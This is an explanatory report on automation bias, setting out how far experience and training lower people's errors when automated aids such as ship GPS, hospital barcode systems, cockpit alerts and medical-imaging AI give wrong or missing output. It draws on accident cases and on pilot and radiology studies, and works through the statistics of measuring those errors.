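# Do expertise and training reduce automation-bias errors?

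## Automation-bias errors and what counts as expertise or training

People show automation bias when they use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. An aid is any system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends, from a cockpit warning light to an AI program that proposes a diagnosis. Researchers first studied the bias in aviation and later found it in medicine and other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it among people who make decisions with AI, and says its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result. The bias leads people to miss problems that the aid does not flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Researchers disagree about how much less often experienced or trained people make these errors than novices do, partly because they differ on what counts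 as an error, as experience and as training.

In one example of a missed problem, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on June 10, 1995, on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. The ship was about 17 miles from where its watch officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Fifty-two minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver had come partly loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. An alarm sounded for one second in the chart room behind the bridge console, but the console display did not visibly change.

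By the following evening, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the second officer had several reasons to doubt the ship's position but acted on none of them. He had not seen a buoy that he expected to pass. Lookouts had reported red lights not normally visible from the traffic lane, and then blue and white water ahead. He also had a separate positioning system, Loran-C, which he knew to be accurate in the area.

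Wrong advice contributed to a hospital overdose. In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco, gave a patient 39 antibiotic pills at once when the correct dose was one, as the physician Robert Wachter told UCSF (2015). The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) describes what the nurse did. The dose seemed like a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. When she scanned the barcode on the first pill, the system showed an intended dose of 39. She wondered whether the patient, a 16-year-old boy, was on some research program, and gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

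The grounding was an omission error, which means failing to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. The overdose was a commission error, which means following an aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots in highly automated cockpits, attribute both kinds of error to people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement", a mental shortcut they take instead of vigilantly seeking information.

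Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of this research, distinguishes two ways a commission error can happen. Some people follow a directive without looking at anything else, while others look, see the contradiction and follow the directive anyway. The nurse is closer to the second group, since she noticed that the dose was odd. Verification means checking the aid's output against independent information before acting, and her scan did not do this because it returned the same order she doubted.

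Complacency, a related term, means checking an automated function less than its reliability warrants. This habit can go on for years without leading to an error. For example, the Royal Majesty's second officer plotted his hourly positions from the GPS and did not regularly compare them with the Loran-C. This would have caused no error on any voyage where the GPS worked.

### Counting the errors

Single cases cannot show how often an error occurs. That requires an error probability, which Hanover College's *Error* defines as the number of errors divided by the total number of opportunities for the error. *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)* defines the same quantity as the probability that an error will occur when someone performs a given task. Neither definition specifies what counts as an opportunity, which matters a great deal with automated aids. An opportunity for an automation-bias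 error is an occasion when the aid is wrong or fails to flag a real problem. Occasions when the aid is right do not belong in the denominator, because nobody can make the error then.

One of Skitka's experiments shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Eighty undergraduates worked through eight simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong directive on another six, so each student using it had six opportunities for an omission error and six for a commission error. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, which is 41% of the opportunities but only about 2% of all 100 events. Using all 100 events also hides the problem because the aid helped overall. Students who had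 it responded correctly to about 89 of the events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

An analyst who wants the risk per use can recover it by multiplication:

risk per use = probability that the aid is wrong or silent × probability that the person then errs

For omission errors in Skitka's experiment, this gives 0.06 × 0.41, or about 0.024. Engineers can lower the product by making the aid more reliable, even if users check it less. A falling error rate per use is therefore no evidence that people have become better at catching the aid's mistakes. To the extent that expertise and training help people catch those mistakes, they lower the second factor, the share of mistakes that users miss.

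### What "experience" can mean

Studies of automation bias use "expertise" to mean at least four things. The first is skill at the task without the aid, such as navigating by landmarks or knowing what a normal dose looks like. The second is years of service, which are easy to record and often stand in for task skill. The third is familiarity with the aid, meaning time spent working with that system. The fourth is having seen the aid fail, which may happen in someone's first week on the job or not in ten years.

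The officers of the Royal Majesty differed greatly in experience and training. The chief officer had gone to sea since 1971 and had stood watches on this ship for 30 of the previous 36 months, so he knew the equipment in daily use. But on the evening of the grounding he took a radar target for the buoy he expected and did not confirm it by eye, because the console display led him to think he didn't need to. The second officer had held a license since 1984, but this was his first ship with an integrated bridge system, and he had begun to stand watches alone after three weeks of on-the-job training. He had learned the equipment by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision in routine conditions. The NTSB concluded that he "probably had very little experience in recognizing and coping with system malfunctions".

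*The Nurse*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, Wachter's book on the case, recounts that the nurse had come to the hospital straight out of nursing school and had worked there for about 10 months. She was a novice by years of service but knew enough to find 39 pills strange. Her doubt did not lead to checking. Wachter's explanation is that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are". If he is right, familiarity with a dependable aid could weaken checking while growing task expertise strengthens it. A study that records only years in the job would then mix these opposite effects, and could find no benefit from experience even though task expertise protects against errors.

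### What "training" can mean

Training varies just as much. In extra task practice, people repeat the work more, usually with an aid that functions properly. Warnings and instruction cover how the aid works, when it can be wrong, or people's tendency to rely on it too much. In failure-exposure training, people practice with an aid that fails, so they encounter its errors before real use.

The Royal Majesty's officers had learned mostly through practice. The autopilot's maker offered classroom and simulator courses, but the ship's owner had bought none. The NTSB recommended that cruise lines give bridge officers initial and recurrent formal training in technical information, equipment functions and operating procedures. Such training would have taught the officers that the GPS receiver could fall back on dead reckoning, which they apparently did not know. Failure-exposure training would go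 further. An instructor might cut the GPS signal during a simulated passage, with no prominent alarm, and leave the trainee to discover the fault from the buoys, the lights and the Loran-C. Part of the case for this training is that people tend to handle an aid's first failure worse than later ones (the first-failure effect), and a simulator lets them experience that first failure before they face one at sea.

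These approaches may have quite different effects, so we know little about a group of operators if we know only that they were "trained". The students in Skitka's study, for instance, received a simple warning that the aid could give faulty information and that their other instruments were always accurate. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. A warning can therefore leave many errors in place, but we can't tell whether this one reduced them, because no group used the aid without a warning.

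### Measuring the difference

Suppose that novices and experienced operators each work through 100 cases in which an aid gives wrong advice, and that both groups also work through the same cases without the aid. The numbers are invented.

| | Novices | Experienced operators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when the aid is wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Errors on the same cases without the aid | 30 | 10 |
| Excess error | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

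The simplest comparison is the difference between the error rates when the aid is wrong, which is 40% minus 20%, or 20 percentage points. The risk ratio divides one rate by the other, giving 20/40, or 0.5, so experienced operators err half as often.

The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of error, which are errors divided by non-errors. The odds are 20/80 for experienced operators and 40/60 for novices, so the odds ratio is 0.375. When errors are rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. With 2 errors per 100 in one group and 4 per 100 in the other, the odds ratio is 0.49 and the risk ratio is 0.5. But automation-bias errors are often common when measured against the right denominator, and the odds ratio then makes the difference between groups look larger than the risk ratio does. A reader who mistook 0.375 for a risk ratio would expect 15 errors from the experienced group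 instead of 20.

Excess error is the error rate when the aid is wrong minus the error rate on the same cases without the aid. In the example it is 10 points for both groups, so the aid's bad advice adds as many errors for the experienced operators as for the novices. The experienced operators make half as many errors with the aid because they make fewer errors without it. The error rates of 20% and 40% show how many mistakes will get through, while the excess error in the last row shows whether experience protects against the aid itself.

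Skitka's experiment was designed to allow this comparison, since students without the aid faced the same six events. They missed 0.18 of them on average, or 3%, so the excess error was about 38 percentage points. Commission errors are harder to compare this way because people without the aid receive no directives to follow. Studies of diagnosis usually get around this by comparing wrong answers on the same cases with and without the aid.

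Other studies measure automation bias differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI predictions. They counted automation bias only when wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgment, and found a rate of 7%. This count excludes cases in which an expert was wrong alone and stayed wrong with the aid. They also cite a meta-analysis in which erroneous clinical aids raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26%, a relative increase equivalent to a risk ratio of 1.26. If clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with a faulty aid, an increase of five percentage points, so the 7% and the 26% could easily describe effects of similar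 size.

### Why the size of the effect matters

Safety analysts quantify the effects of expertise and training through human reliability analysis, the engineering practice of estimating the probability that people fail at defined tasks. They typically start from a base error probability and adjust it by a multiplier for conditions such as inexperience or poor training. Regulators may then rely on the result when they judge whether a system with a human check is safe enough. If an aid is wrong 1,000 times a year across a hospital group and the base error probability is 0.4, the analyst expects 400 errors to get through before giving any credit for experience. A multiplier of 0.5 for experienced staff reduces that to 200. If the true multiplier is 0.9, the real number is 360, and the safety case has left out 160 errors a year. Giving too little credit can also direct money to safeguards that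 add less than good training would have.

The evidence for such credits is disputed on two points, the first of which is expertise. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), an influential review, concludes that automation bias occurs in both naive and expert participants. However, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker evidence of the bias, or none, in studies that gave domain experts tasks resembling their real work. Both findings can be true, because the bias can occur in experts and still be much rarer among them, though how much rarer is an open question.

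The other dispute is over training. The 2010 review states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, argues that education and AI-specific training can reduce it. But cadets differ from the public in more than their training, so the comparison alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to training.

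## The case that experience protects little

The best-known statement of the view that experience protects little is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They find automation bias in both experts and novices, and conclude that complacency also affects both groups and "cannot be overcome with simple practice".

Neither conclusion establishes how much less often experts err, but the studies of professionals are striking because participants often failed at tasks central to their jobs.

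### Errors among pilots and controllers

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an electronic checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots followed the advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional paper checklist. Since most pilots with the paper checklist avoided this mistake, a lack of skill cannot explain most of the errors.

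Mosier and colleagues followed this in 1998 with a simulator study of airline pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The automation sometimes failed without alerting the pilots, and they missed 55% of these failures. When a false warning of an engine fire appeared, all of the pilots shut the engine down, though Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) says "virtually all" did. The same article reports that the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of a fire.

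Many of the pilots who shut down the engine later "remembered" seeing other signs of fire that had never been there, so they apparently believed that the evidence had been good. A pilot might also shut down an engine on a doubtful warning as a precaution, because an airliner can fly with one engine out, while an engine fire that the crew ignores may destroy the aircraft. But a pilot who knowingly acted on thin evidence for that reason would have no need to remember more.

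The false memories also suggest how expertise could work against a pilot. A layperson who saw the same warning could remember only the warning, because filling in the missing signs requires knowing what normally accompanies an engine fire. This is speculative, since the study did not test laypeople, but it would help explain why knowing the right cues did not lead the pilots to look for them.

Two other studies compared experts' performance with and without an aid. In 2001 Scott Galster and Parasuraman found that general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments detected engine malfunctions less well with a cockpit alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman reported a similar result for air traffic controllers using an aid that predicts conflicts, where two aircraft are on course to pass too close. When the aid failed to predict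 a conflict, controllers were less likely to spot it than when they worked without the aid.

These results are harder to dismiss than a high error rate alone. Experts may do badly in a simulator because the scenario is hard or unfamiliar rather than because of the aid. Here, similar experts did better at similar tasks without the aid, so the professionals had the skill to catch the problem but used it less when an aid was also monitoring for it.

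### Film readers and unmarked cancers

Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found a large effect in 2004 among experienced film readers, the specialists who examine mammograms for signs of breast cancer. Some readers used a computer-aided detection program, which marks areas that look suspicious. Of the cancers that the program failed to mark, readers without it detected 46%, while readers who used it detected only 21%.

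The miss rate was 54% without the aid and 79% with it, an excess error of 25 percentage points. The unaided rate was already high, probably because cancers that a program overlooks tend to be hard for people to see as well. This makes the result more worrying, because these are the cases where an experienced reader is most useful to a screening service. When the aid failed to mark these cancers, readers missed more than half of those they would otherwise have detected.

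The film readers also had fewer distractions than the pilots. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found that automation bias appears even when people have only one task, such as reading scans. Early researchers had often attributed the bias to divided attention, since a pilot who is flying, navigating and talking on the radio has little time to check instruments. The review's finding implies that experience that frees up attention by making routine work automatic would not be enough to remove the bias.

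### Why skill might go unused

Jovchevski and colleagues divide explanations of automation bias into two accounts. On the cognitive-heuristic account, people follow automated cues to save mental effort. On the overtrust account, they trust a system more than its reliability warrants because it has a good reputation or has worked well for them in the past.

Neither account gives much reason to expect experience to protect people. Experts save effort too, and they are fast largely because they know which steps they can usually skip. If overtrust is the cause, years of work with a dependable system could make the problem worse.

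A simplified calculation shows how experience with an aid could lead even an operator who reasons well to miss more of its errors. Suppose that the operator begins with no idea how reliable the aid is and then sees it give *n* correct outputs in a row. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next output is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 8% after 10 correct outputs and about 0.1% after 1,000. A veteran therefore has much less reason than a newcomer to check the next output. If the veteran checks less often as a result, a larger share of the aid's rare failures will get through, even if the veteran is better at the underlying job. This would not necessarily be complacency, because the aid's reliability might not warrant more checking.

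Experience may both increase and decrease clinicians' reliance on technology. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient safety magazine PSQH, describes the evidence on experience as conflicting. Growing confidence in their own decisions makes people rely less on technology, while growing familiarity with it can make them rely on it more. The article takes both points from a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues.

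Errors may also depend on how responsible people feel for checking, which need not grow with experience. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Similarly, Skitka found that students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

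Both findings rest on self-reports, and the students answered their questionnaire after the flights, when some may have been explaining how they had just behaved. The pilot finding also came from a post hoc analysis. Still, a sense of responsibility went with fewer errors in two groups with very different experience. If responsibility matters more than skill, a conscientious novice could catch more of an aid's mistakes than a captain who leaves the checking to the computer.

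### Flight hours and errors

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues also found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This is the most direct support for the view that experience protects little, and taken at face value it shows that experience makes omission errors more likely.

The study's comparison of pilots by experience does not deserve much weight. Even the "inexperienced" participants were professional pilots of automated aircraft, so it cannot show what separates professionals from beginners. Pilots with more hours may also differ in age, in the aircraft they trained on and in how long they have used this kind of automation, and any of these could affect their errors.

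Total flight time may also be a poor measure of skill. *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012) reports on an Australian study that found low-time airline pilots just as capable as their more experienced colleagues during normal flight operations. The study did not examine failures of automated aids, but if extra hours add little to ordinary performance once an airline has selected and trained its pilots, we should not expect them to predict much about who will catch an automation failure. A weak or even reversed relationship between hours and errors would then be little evidence about the value of expertise.

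Chance can also distort the results, because people with the same experience vary a great deal. In Skitka's first experiment, one student followed none of the six wrong directives, while 23% of the students followed all six. In a second experiment with the same flight software, students made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of six, with a standard deviation of 1.81. If experience halved this average and left the spread unchanged, a researcher would need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two averages. Studies of professional pilots seldom have that many participants, so they could easily miss a large benefit of experience or find a harmful effect that isn't there.

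The evidence from pilots has changed little. When Jovchevski and colleagues discussed experience in 2026, they still cited the 1998 pilot finding. They used it as a counterexample to a mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that experience in that experiment "attenuated the effect but did not remove it". Jovchevski and colleagues drew no general conclusion about whether experience helps.

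### From occurrence to size

To know how much experience protects, we need the error rates of both novices and experts. When experts miss 2% of an aid's failures, experience is useless if novices also miss 2%, but it prevents almost all of the errors if novices miss 60%. Experts err in both cases, and most of the studies above have no matched novice group, so we cannot use them to tell the cases apart by direct comparison.

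However, the error rates in these studies are high enough to limit how much experience could be helping. Novices cannot err more than 100% of the time, so if experts err 75% of the time, the risk ratio between experts and novices on that task must be at least 0.75. This means that expertise prevents at most a quarter of the errors that novices would make. The table applies this reasoning to the four rates reported above.

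| Error | Experts' error rate | Lowest possible risk ratio | Most that expertise could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the wrong engine on an electronic checklist's advice (1992) | 75% | 0.75 | 25% |
| Missing failures that the automation did not announce (1998) | 55% | 0.55 | 45% |
| Shutting down an engine after a false fire warning (1998) | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Missing cancers that the program did not mark (2004) | 79% | 0.79 | 21% |

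This supports the pessimistic view better than the fact that experts err. If these rates are accurate, an analyst who halved the error probability for experienced staff, as in the earlier hospital example, would be wrong about every task in the table.

But the rates come from samples, so they may not be accurate. Suppose a rate of 75% came from 9 pilots out of 12. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 95%. At the lower end, expertise could be preventing 57% of errors instead of 25%.

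The limits also apply only to the tasks studied. Researchers studying automation bias have to choose failures that people will often miss, since they can't learn anything from a failure that everyone catches. This raises the experts' error rates and leaves little room for novices to do worse. On an easier failure, experts might err 5% of the time and novices 50%. The results in the table don't rule this out, and such failures may be common in ordinary work.

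People who make many errors with an aid can also still be skilled at the task. Untrained people reading the mammograms in Alberdi's study would presumably have found far fewer than 46% of the unmarked cancers on their own. Their excess error might then have been smaller than the experts' 25 points, because they had fewer detections to lose. In that case the experts would be more affected by the aid but still find more cancers.

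An early study by Indramani Singh, Parasuraman and colleagues, published in 1998, directly compared pilots and non-pilots as they monitored an automated system for failures. The pilots, who averaged about 440 flight hours, detected more failures but were still complacent. The result supports Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that complacency extends to people with relevant training, but it is also evidence that such people catch more failures.

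The study is probably weak evidence about veterans, however. A pilot with 440 hours is well short of the 1,500 that US rules normally require for an airline transport pilot certificate. It is also unclear why the pilots did better. They may have checked the automation more often, or they may have checked it as rarely as the others but recognized faults faster when they looked. The first would mean that experience reduces complacency, and the second that it only offsets some of the harm complacency does.

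### Whether students can stand in for novices

Since so few studies include novices, it is tempting to borrow a novice error rate from experiments on students. The obvious candidate is Skitka's first experiment, which she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, with its rates of 41% for omission errors and 65% for commission errors. (Skitka's report to NASA also gives the students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, which would mean that they missed 35%, but this does not match the average number of misses that she reports.)

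Journalists applied the student results to cockpits early on. Aviation Today argued that the difference between students with and without the aid "should set off alarm bells of concern about modern cockpit design". This may be a fair warning about automation, but the students' results cannot serve as a baseline for pilots.

The airline pilots made errors at higher rates than the students, but the gap mostly reflects differences between the tasks and is not good evidence that experience is harmful. The pilots missed 55% of unannounced failures and the students missed 41%, a risk ratio of about 1.3. Their commission error rates were 100% and 65%, a ratio of about 1.5.

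The students' task needed almost no expertise. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Two five-minute practice flights were enough to prepare them. Without the aid, students caught 97% of the events the aid would have missed, so an expert could hardly have done better. Such a task can test whether people look at the gauges, but not how much it helps to know which gauges matter, which is much of what a pilot learns.

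The students also had more reason to be suspicious, since the experimenters had warned them about the aid. On average they believed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Airline pilots come to the simulator after years of using fire warnings and flight computers that almost always worked. If the pilots checked less than the students did, this may be because the aids they used at work were more reliable.

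Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on the 2010 review, note that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis. It also varies with workload, time pressure and how critical the event seems. A student has nothing to lose by wrongly pressing a button, unlike a pilot who could lose the aircraft by ignoring a fire warning.

The omission rate varies even among students. In Skitka's second experiment, students made an average of 1.85 omission errors, or 31% of the opportunities, which is 10 points lower than in the first. The software and the kind of participant were the same, but there were fewer flights and some students worked in pairs, though working in pairs did not significantly change the number of errors. The commission rate was almost the same as in the first experiment, at 64% of the wrong directives for students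 who received the usual instructions. Because the omission rate differed by 10 points between two groups of undergraduates, it is hard to conclude anything from a 14-point difference between undergraduates and airline pilots.

Comparing excess errors is also inconclusive, because the film readers' task was much harder than the students' even without the aid. The aid added 38 percentage points to the students' omission rate and 25 points to the film readers' miss rate, which makes the experts look less affected. But the film readers had far fewer detections to lose. They lost 54% of the detections they would have made without the aid, compared with 39% for the students, which makes the experts look more affected.

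The student experiments do help answer the narrower question of where the bias comes from. People who had used an aid for only minutes and knew it could be wrong still missed events that nearly everyone without it caught. Long careers with reliable automation therefore can't be the only cause. This makes it less likely that an employer could avoid the problem by hiring people new to automation.

A usable baseline for pilots would have to come from trainees who can read the instruments but have little flying experience. They would need to fly the same scenarios as the airline pilots, with the same failures, both with and without the automation.

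## The case that expertise protects a great deal

Researchers in medical imaging have made the comparison that the pilot studies lack. In five studies published since 2023, they gave wrong advice from an AI system to readers (people who interpret medical images) with different levels of experience. In all five, the advice did less harm to the judgments of the more experienced readers. In one study of brain scans, it did no measurable harm to the judgments of the most experienced.

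### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from 0 to 6 on BI-RADS, a standard scale. Category 2 means a benign finding, category 3 a probably benign finding that needs an early recheck, and category 4 a suspicious abnormality. A one-category error can therefore change what happens to the patient next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

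| Group | Readers | Experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | A few months at most | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | About 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | About 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accounts differ slightly on how much experience the least experienced group had. Hall (2023), in *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, gives a mean of five months, while the charity Breastcancer.org, in *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), gives zero to two months.

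The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the beginners. Radiologists with about a year of experience were right only 5 percentage points more often than the beginners, and those with 11 years were right another 21 points more often. The very experienced radiologists also had a much lower score for following suggestions that were too high (1.2, compared with 4.0 for the beginners and 2.4 for the middle group).

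Other writers cite the same experiment to support the opposite view. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, notes that "even the most experienced readers exhibited this bias". Breastcancer.org goes further, saying that the radiologists' experience level "didn't matter". The societies are right, since the very experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Dratsch called that result surprising in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But Breastcancer.org's summary doesn't fit the results the site goes on to report.

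The main weakness of the experiment is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't calculate excess error. Very experienced radiologists would probably have done better on the 12 mammograms anyway, so some of their 26-point lead over the beginners may be ordinary skill. The accuracy of about 80% with correct suggestions can't serve as the baseline, because it comes from different mammograms and from readers who were shown the right answer.

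*Augmentation or erosion?* also objects that the AI was simulated and that the readings had no consequences for patients. These are good reasons not to expect the same error rates in a clinic, but weaker reasons to doubt the difference between the groups, since all three worked under the same conditions.

### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed. The radiologists read each scan once with commercial detection software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On 10 of the scans, the software had marked an aneurysm where there was none.

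Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists with 2 to 3 years, and three were neuroradiologists with 4 to 14 years. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how often they gave a 1 to places the software had wrongly marked.

| Group | Without the software | With the software's false mark |
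|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

This is some of the best evidence that expertise protects people from being misled by the aid. The neuroradiologists were no more confident than the residents about these places when they worked alone, so better unaided performance can't explain why the groups differed when the software was wrong.

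The false marks also changed what the residents recommended. They asked for a follow-up MRI scan on 9 of the 30 occasions without the software and on 21 with it, while the neuroradiologists went from 8 to 6. The neuroradiologists did use the software, since they read the scans 23% faster with it. But the residents also benefited more from it. Their detection of real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100% with the software, while the neuroradiologists' rose from 94% to 97%.

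Each group had three people, so one reader's habits could change the result considerably. Moving from a rating of 1 to 2 is also not really an error, because 2 still means an aneurysm is unlikely. On a stricter measure, the share of patients without aneurysms whom the residents correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, but that difference could be due to chance.

Recognizing a false alarm may not be enough to protect the patient, either. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Kim and colleagues heard comments like this from some of their more experienced readers. In a clinic, an expert who doubts the AI's finding could therefore still make the same commission error as a novice.

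### X-rays and knee scans

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant saw three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first judged the images without AI feedback, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's verdict with a percentage confidence.

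The AI was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations. On these, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, the students gained 13.0 points and the radiographers 14.7. The radiographers lost less from bad advice and gained at least as much from good advice, which suggests that they could to some extent tell the two apart, rather than simply relying on the aid less.

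However, the difference between the two falls in accuracy is fragile. The accuracy figures after the AI's wrong verdicts are averages of the percentages for each examination, and they rest on only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. The gap is much smaller if we pool the individual decisions, with falls of 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers. A clearer difference is that students said the AI's verdict changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for radiographers.

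The viewing conditions may have hidden some of the benefit of expertise. About 43% of participants used a mobile phone, and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation. Even a skilled radiographer has little chance of catching a wrong verdict if they can't make out a fine fracture on a small screen.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to check 200 knee scans for a rupture of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury. They did this once with an AI system and once without. Nine were sports medicine specialists, 16 were trainees in the field, and 15 were general orthopedists who saw such injuries but had no systematic training in sports medicine.

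Wang and colleagues, like Rosbach and colleagues, counted only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct diagnosis. This happened 1.6 times per specialist, 3.1 times per trainee and 4.5 times per general orthopedist. The AI was wrong on only about 18 of the 200 scans, so the three groups were misled on about 9%, 17% and 25% of the scans it got wrong. Without the AI, specialists were right on 96.5% of all scans and general orthopedists on 79.0%, so specialists had more correct diagnoses that wrong advice could overturn. The rates may understate how well specialists resisted that advice.

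The study also gives an odds ratio of 4.73 for general orthopedists compared with specialists, but this does not measure the increase in the risk of being misled. It comes from a model that ranks outcomes from misled to unchanged to corrected, and the AI corrected general orthopedists about eight times as often as specialists. The ratio of the misled counts is 2.9.

Some of these reversals would have happened without the AI, because clinicians don't always give the same answer to the same scan. When the AI was wrong, clinicians also switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, about half as often as they switched the other way. On scans where the AI was wrong, all 40 clinicians taken together erred about 23% of the time without it and 33% with it, an excess of about 10 percentage points.

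The clinicians themselves were unaware of the problem. Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of them, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

### Doctors, medical students and the public

The largest study, led by researchers at MIT and Columbia University, tested advice on skin diseases, including explanations written by a large language model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, and reported the results in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), and Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describe the same experiments, so they are not independent evidence.

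Members of the public looked at 12 images and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 images and wrong on 2. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a plain-language explanation written by a language model. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. But when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points among people who saw only its answer and confidence, and by 21.1 points among those who also read an explanation. When the AI was right and gave an explanation, accuracy rose by 13.4 points.

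The physicians had a harder task. They saw an image and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with help from a list of 445 diseases. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever form of explanation came with it, and Columbia's article calls their expertise a "firewall".

But the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw two or three images with wrong advice. If they were right on 11.5% of these as well, the whole group had only about 44 correct diagnoses that wrong advice could have overturned. Accuracy also would not have fallen when a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

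The comparison with medical students is fairer, because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got wrong every image that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. Participants with more expertise in skin disease were also less likely to be deferential.

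But this measure is flawed because it classes people as deferential even if they would have got those images wrong without any advice. A physician who was right 11.5% of the time and ignored the AI would still have had about a 74% chance of counting as deferential. The difference between students and physicians may therefore partly reflect their skill at diagnosis. The same flaw affects the finding Zewe reports that the most deferential users performed worst on their own.

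The study supports the claim that wrong advice rarely led physicians to abandon a diagnosis they had already got right. Columbia's article goes further and says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". That is too strong for a comparison of two groups, particularly since the physicians averaged only six years in practice.

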